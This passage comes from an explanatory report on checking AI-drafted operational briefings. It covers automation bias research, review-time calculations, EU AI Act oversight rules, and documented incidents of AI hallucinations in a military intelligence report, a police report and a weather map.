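Readers checked about 21% faster with links and felt slightly more confident, but they were just as likely to find the errors without them. Each version of the display had about 120 readings, and only about 60 of those contained an error, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

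The result is still surprising, because links should help most with this kind of error. Anyone who hovered over the 38 would have seen that it was a team percentage, not Curry's points. The mismatch is similar to the one in the Greek assistant, where the label "Unit B output" appeared beside a claim about Unit A. It suggests that readers can miss a mismatch even when it is visible.

Links to sources did improve accuracy in the court study, where finding the evidence was harder. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students the same kind of debt cases. An AI assistant suggested whether each requirement was satisfied and highlighted the relevant quotes and tables in the file. With this help, students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching, with up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time.

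The legal assistant also suggested an answer, so the two studies differ in more than their links. Still, comparing them suggests that links save time when the data are in one table on the same screen, and that they may also improve accuracy when a reviewer would otherwise have to search many pages. An outage request with free-text notes and attachments is more like the court file than the basketball table.

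### How long should a reviewer check?

Lijo offers a simple formula for how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer who keeps looking finds an existing error after κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error takes R minutes, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the checking time that minimizes the total cost is

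V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Checking costs more than it saves below the threshold q†, which is 0.85% with Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. The table applies these values to a briefing with 30 figures, again assuming independent errors.

| Figures wrong | Briefings with an error before review | Best checking time | Briefings with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
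| 1% | 26% | 17 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.017% | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better model shortens the review, but it doesn't reduce delivered errors until its drafts are so good that checking them takes more time than it saves. From then on, the reader gets the draft unchecked. If an error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and the briefing in the middle row warrants about 18 minutes of review.

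The formula also shows that a reviewer who trusts the briefings too much will spend too little time checking them. If 26% of briefings contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 2.6% do, the best checking time appears to be under six minutes. Errors then get through in 8.5% of briefings, ten times as many as if the reviewer knew the true rate. Because the reviews are shorter, this would look like an improvement to a manager who tracks only review times.

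Lijo tested AI reviewers, not people, on briefs based on company filings, each with nine figures to check. When the reviewer was told the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was told a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Human reviewers may react less strongly, but a vendor's accuracy claim could still affect how carefully they read.

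SymGen's readers saved time but found no more errors. This doesn't fit the prediction that making errors quicker to find lowers q† and so reduces delivered errors as well as checking time. However, a study of that size could have missed a modest improvement.

### Choosing a review design

The simplest design puts the source value beside each figure, as in "58 MW (plan: 85 MW)", so the reviewer only has to compare two numbers instead of searching for the record. The display should also show the entity and time from the record. Otherwise, "Unit A runs at 85 MW (plan: 85 MW)" will look correct even if the plan value is for a different unit or time.

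Highlighting only the figures that a program could not verify saves more time, but nobody looks at the errors the program missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Reviewers either check only the cases that an AI system flags or also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. In part of the analysis, the AI catches 80% of AI-detectable errors, and the chance that a reviewer corrects a real flagged error varies.

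| Reviewer's success with flagged errors | Jurisdictions reaching the error target, flags only | Flags plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Reviewers who check only flagged items reach the target in fewer places than mediocre reviewers who also look elsewhere, even if they correct every flagged error. The rates are assumptions, so the size of the gap won't carry over to a control room, but reviewers there who check only flags will still miss the errors that software doesn't flag. If software detects 80% of errors and people correct 80% of those it flags, 36% remain. Reviewers can also disagree about flags, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which ten clinicians had only fair agreement on whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Reviewers should disagree less about flags on numbers than about flags on clinical wording.

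In another design, the reviewer works out a figure before reading the draft's version. Someone who has already added 120 and 85 can't be misled by a "215" on the page. The students without an aid in Skitka's first experiment worked in a comparable way, straight from the gauges and map, and missed only 3% of the events in question, but the experiment didn't test recalculation. The method is slow, so it makes most sense for the few figures that someone will act on directly, such as the total supply at the evening peak.

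The pairs in Skitka's second experiment did no better than students working alone, although two readers would catch 84% of errors if each independently caught 60% (1 − 0.4²). The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a colleague on shift has other jobs. Both watched the same screen at the same time, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from separate reviews. Worledge and colleagues used separate reviews to build their answer key, with three assistants labelling each case and the majority deciding. A control room could similarly have the second reader start from the plan without knowing what the first had approved.

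Sampling audits measure the error rate but do little to protect the reader of a given night's briefing, since thoroughly checking one briefing in ten finds at most about a tenth of the errors. They are also slow. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 error-free drafts in a row, or almost a year of nightly briefings, to show that a model is below the 0.85% threshold.

Seeded test errors measure the reviewers. A supervisor plants known errors in practice copies and counts how many the reviewers find. If they catch a share s of the planted errors and also find F real ones, then

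real errors still in the text ≈ F × (1 − s) ÷ s

If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors (s = 0.75) and find six real ones, about two real errors remain. With only 20 planted errors, the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from one to six. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A test made up of obviously wrong digits would overstate the reviewers' catch rate, so it should include wrong-record errors and omissions. Planted errors must stay in the practice copies so that the control room doesn't introduce errors into a live briefing.

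### Do "verified" marks make readers careless?

A program can put a tick beside each figure it has matched to its record, but readers may then stop thinking about the ticked figures and perhaps about everything else. Skitka's students missed far more unannounced events when they had an aid, which gives this concern some support. SymGen's readers also became slightly more confident without becoming more accurate. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* points out that the model could cite the wrong variable without the human checker noticing.

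Defenders of the marks reply that the marks leave reviewers more time for claims that software cannot check. SymGen's links did save time. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

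How people use the time they save matters more than the saving itself. Readers using SymGen finished earlier. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid did much of the monitoring for events, but students did no better at the joystick task and did not find the session any easier. Reviewers might spend the effort they save on checking unmarked claims, but this is unproven because neither study asked people to do so.

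The marks are still useful if the control room decides in advance what the reviewer should spend time on. It could give the reviewer a list of the unmarked claims and the plan entries that the briefing doesn't mention, to confirm one by one. The wording of the mark also matters, because readers could take "verified" to mean that someone had checked the whole sentence, whereas "Matches plan, Unit B, 06:00" shows what the program compared.

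### Trained operators under time pressure

Most of these experiments used students or paid volunteers, who know far less about the data than a grid operator does. An operator's knowledge helps with spotting implausible figures but doesn't obviously help with plausible ones, and research on trained people gives little reason to expect experience to remove the bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in a control room on a busy evening.

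Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this was a correlation found afterwards, so these pilots may simply have been more careful. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking a figure may therefore be mistaken, and a log of the records the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

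People with an automated aid tend to miss what the aid misses, especially when they are busy. This pattern carries over from the students to the control room better than the percentages do. SymGen's readers knew that about half of the summaries might be faulty, while an operator may go weeks without seeing an error and has less reason to look for one. Operators might do better than the students because they know the equipment, or worse because errors are rarer and they have less time.

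Tests of new tools often measure speed and workload more than error detection. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten drone operators complete simulated rescue missions. A language model planned each mission, and the operator saw a plain-language summary and could check the model's reasoning and code before approving the plan. Compared with traditional controls, the system cut completion time by about 64% and reported workload by 43%, and raised the success rate by 7%. The researchers argue that the approval step completely removes the risk of model errors during execution. That is true only if the operator spots faulty plans, and an operator who reads only the summary could approve a plan whose code does something different.

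### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so awareness alone is unlikely to help a reader notice that L4 is missing.

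This rule covers only some operational reports. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or when it dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A tool whose figures feed directly into switching decisions is more likely to be high-risk than one that only drafts a nightly outage summary.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply and emergency dispatch. A control room should confirm the date now in force before making plans.

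## How often do errors reach operators, and with what results?

None of the operators, vendors or regulators covered so far gives a figure for how often errors in reports written by language models reach operators, though one may exist elsewhere. Measuring this requires comparing finished reports with the source data after every check is complete.

Several published figures come close to measuring how often errors reach operators. The 1.47% hallucination rate that clinicians found is for draft notes, so it doesn't show how many errors remain after a doctor corrects and signs them. The Greek assistant gave incomplete answers that passed every software check, but only in tests, not in live grid operation. The audit of Los Angeles debt cases does give a true rate of errors in delivered documents, because the court had already ruled, but people wrote those documents.

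The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. Three of them are well enough documented to show where the checks failed.

### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship circulated across the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, made the episode public for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes CNN's account of what happened:

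1. An analyst at a US special operations command queried an AI chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, which is the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
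4. The military prepared to intercept and board the ship.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the error and called off the boarding.

CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the key passages of its story. Two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", so this most quoted remark is less well supported than the outline of the episode.

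None of these accounts mentions anyone comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest before the report went out. The standard format probably made the error harder to notice, since readers had no obvious sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they examined the report just before the operation. The Pentagon's principles require that military AI be traceable and reliable, and that people exercise judgment over its use. But according to CNN, systems and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

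A simple check of the claim against the intelligence behind it finally worked. It would have taken far less effort before the report circulated.

The error was a misidentified cargo, so a program that compares only numbers would not have caught it. Software could have compared the cargo named in the report with the manifest, if it had both in a usable form. It is unclear whether that would have exposed the error, because CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and nobody has published the manifest. The chatbot may have contradicted the manifest or drawn an unsupported conclusion from the other intelligence. News outlets also differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst, while CNN's text attributes it to the chatbot.

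The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the incident. Their letter refers to a "potential" AI hallucination. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish the failures. The senators were citing public reports, so neither their letter nor the articles that summarize it provide a second source for CNN's story.

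The same letter mentions a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. If so, the platform may have reproduced its data accurately, and checking its output against that data would have found no error.

### A football match that never took place

The police case is much better documented. On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without the Israeli club's supporters. A safety advisory group, which advises the city council on sports ground safety, had recommended on 16 October that those supporters get no tickets. West Midlands Police had told the group that it preferred this option. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the force for a written report on the intelligence behind its assessment, for a further meeting on 24 October.

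That report described a match that never took place, between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in the UK. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated at the government's request. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccurate statements, seven of them about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

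| In the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed | 1,200 according to Dutch police, about 2,000 according to the force's own records |
| More than 200 fans linked to the Israeli military | Several sources run together and stated as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
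| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | One flag according to Dutch police; three recorded incidents involving flags in official reports |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

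The 5,000 figure looks like a wrong-record error. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had given it to the British force as the number of officers deployed in Paris for an Israeli national team match. The claim about the river reverses who threw whom. Both statements contain some truth, which makes them harder to doubt than a complete invention.

An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors that the force used no AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. He later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Copilot had been used, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

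It is unclear how many of the other errors came from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of that parliamentary inquiry, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but doesn't identify those claims. People can produce such exaggerations without Copilot. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, and most of the errors did make the Maccabi fans look more dangerous.

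The group recommended the ban eight days before it received the written report, and the force's spoken briefing on 16 October did not include the invented match, so it would be wrong to conclude that the match caused the ban. Cooke notes, however, that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their preferred option, and some had already appeared in a letter to the chair on 10 October. The written report still mattered because the chair intended to use it for a completely fresh look at the decision, and the force drew on it for its messages to the media.

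This force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material, but some of the information never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Checking a fixture list would have shown that the West Ham match never happened. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

Poor records also limited the investigation. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police on 1 October took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Nobody recorded the call. Even with about 200 documents and 20 interviews, the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

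### Towns that don't exist

In early January 2026, the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would miss the larger gusts. Neither place exists. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed using generative AI, and that several other place names on the map were misspelled or invented.

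A spokeswoman said a local office had used AI to create the base map for the forecast. The wind probabilities may have come from the usual forecast, with only the labels wrong, but readers can't use a correct probability for a town that doesn't exist. Comparing each label with a list of Idaho place names would have caught the problem before posting.

The spokeswoman said the agency corrected the map quickly. The Washington Post's *'Whata Bod'* reports that the agency deleted a post with the faulty map on Monday, the same day the newspaper asked about it. The forecast had appeared on Saturday, so the public could see the invented towns for about two days. Neither account describes any harm. The agency does not commonly use AI for public material but does not prohibit it.

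The map probably came from an image generator, so it provides little evidence about how well language models copy data into text. Consultancies have also delivered reports with invented citations, but those were research documents rather than briefings that someone acts on within hours or days.

### Why a list of cases can't give a rate

These cases can't be turned into an error rate, because neither the number of faulty reports nor the total number of reports is available here. CNN's account doesn't include how many intelligence reports analysts wrote with AI that spring, and Cooke's letter doesn't include how often West Midlands Police used Copilot.

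Incident databases have the same gap. The AI Incident Database groups news articles by event, and its entry on the weather map lists several headlines. Counting articles would therefore overstate the number of errors, and even a count of entries would omit every error that no journalist covered. OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* (2026), an entry in another incident monitor, describes the same event. Its summary is marked as AI-generated, and the entry does not include the number of forecasts the agency issued.

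The number of publicly known cases depends on four things:

known cases = reports × share with an error × share of errors noticed × share of those made public

Very different error rates can produce the same handful of cases, as two invented scenarios show.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports written | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with an error | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share of errors noticed | 3% | 50% |
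| Share of those made public | 1% | 20% |
| Known cases | 3 | 3 |

The error rate in scenario A is a hundred times as high, but anyone who reads only the news would see no difference.

Many errors probably go unnoticed. If a briefing gives Unit B's output as 58 MW instead of 85 MW, an operator might start another plant, the day's operations might cost slightly more, and nobody would have a reason to look for the cause. Even when someone notices an error, they may not trace it to AI. In the police case, the head of the force had denied using AI, and it took an interviewee's account to link the error to it.

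Unusual errors get more publicity. The ship incident could have led to a conflict between two nuclear powers, the football ban was already a national controversy, and the invented town had a name that people wanted to share. A wrong start time in a maintenance summary has nothing similar to attract attention. Errors can also take months to become public. The ship incident took place in spring and became public in September, so a count for the past few months will be too low.

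The cases do show that plain text errors can get through organizations with trained staff and formal procedures, and that the error is not always in a number.

### A calculation from draft to delivery

A control room that hasn't measured how often errors reach operators can still calculate the rate its own assumptions imply. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of the figures in a model's drafts are wrong, software catches 90% of the wrong figures, and reviewers catch half of those the software misses. Suppose also that each report has 30 figures and the control room issues 20 reports a day.

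If d is the share of figures that are wrong in the draft, s is the share of errors that software catches, and h is the share of the remaining errors that reviewers catch, the share of delivered figures that are wrong is

d × (1 − s) × (1 − h) = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

A week's 140 reports contain 4,200 figures, or 30 per report. If someone corrects every wrong figure they catch, one delivered figure in 2,000 is wrong. If errors are also independent, about 1.5% of reports contain at least one wrong figure (1 − 0.9995³⁰).

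| | Wrong figures a week | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 42 | 26% |
| After the software check | 4.2 | 3.0% |
| After review | 2.1 | 1.5% |

About two faulty reports a week, or about 109 a year, would reach the people who act on them. To cut this to one a year, no more than one figure in about 219,000 could be wrong.

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.5 assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors the software misses. If the control room had instead tested its reviewers on ordinary drafts, without software, and found that they caught half of all errors, that figure might not apply, because the errors the software misses could well be harder for people to catch than the rest.

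A figure from an out-of-date plan is the clearest example of an error that both software and reviewers miss, because a reviewer who opens the plan will find the same wrong figure and approve it. A reviewer and a simple search for the value can also both miss a plausible figure taken from the wrong record.

If reviewers miss every error that the software misses, 4.2 wrong figures a week remain, and the number of faulty reports doubles to about four a week, or 3% of all reports. If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors that the software misses, a little over three reports a week are faulty.

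Overlap between the errors that two checks miss matters more when each check catches more errors on its own. Suppose software and reviewers each catch 90% of errors in separate tests. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get through both, or 0.42 a week. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get through, or 4.2 a week. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases, so the control room has to test the two checks together to find out how many errors get through.

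The calculation covers only wrong figures. Invented matches, misidentified cargoes and omissions like line L4 would add to the total. Many delivered errors do no damage, however. If one in 100 affects a decision, the control room would have about one visible incident a year and more than a hundred faulty reports. Managers who track only incidents could easily believe that nearly every report is correct.

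### Records that would give a real rate

A control room can measure its own delivered-error rate if it keeps the right records from the start. For each report, the log should contain:

- the data that the model read, saved as they were at that moment
- the prompt, the model version and the draft
- the result of each software check
- the reviewer's changes, and which source records the reviewer opened
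- the text that people received, and when they received it

The saved data matter most because the plan may have changed by the time of an audit. The police case shows the harm in losing the original record.

The log should also mark which passages AI wrote, even if a person edited them later. Staff in any office may use a chatbot privately and paste in the answer, and then nobody can count the reports that AI helped to write.

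Next, someone has to check a random sample of delivered reports. The sample must be random because reports that prompted a complaint are more likely to contain errors. The auditor should not be the original reviewer. They should also look for omissions and compare each report with later measurements, such as Unit B's actual output.

Estimating the share of reports that contain errors requires a large audit. If the true rate is 1.5%, an audit of 200 reports would find about three faulty ones, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. That is too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. With 1,000 reports and 15 faulty ones, the interval would be about 0.8% to 2.5%. At ten minutes per report, the larger audit would take 167 hours, which could be spread over a year in which the control room would issue 7,300 reports. Auditors also miss errors, so the control room should test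 them with planted ones.

Operators should have an easy way to flag errors they notice, and these flags are much more useful alongside an audit. Suppose the audit finds 15 faulty reports, and operators had already flagged three of them. That is about a fifth, so 20 flagged reports in a later month would suggest roughly 100 faulty ones. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small, and it becomes misleading if operators get busier or start trusting the system more.

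Regulators could combine results from several operators if every operator disclosed how many reports it issued, how many it audited, how many were faulty and how serious the errors were. Each incident report should state where the error began, which checks it passed and how someone discovered it. The count should include near misses, because a boarding that officials call off at the last minute reveals the same gaps as one that goes ahead.

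The access the senators requested would probably produce a much better account of the ship incident. To estimate an error rate, the inspectors general would also have to examine a random sample of AI-assisted intelligence reports that caused no trouble.
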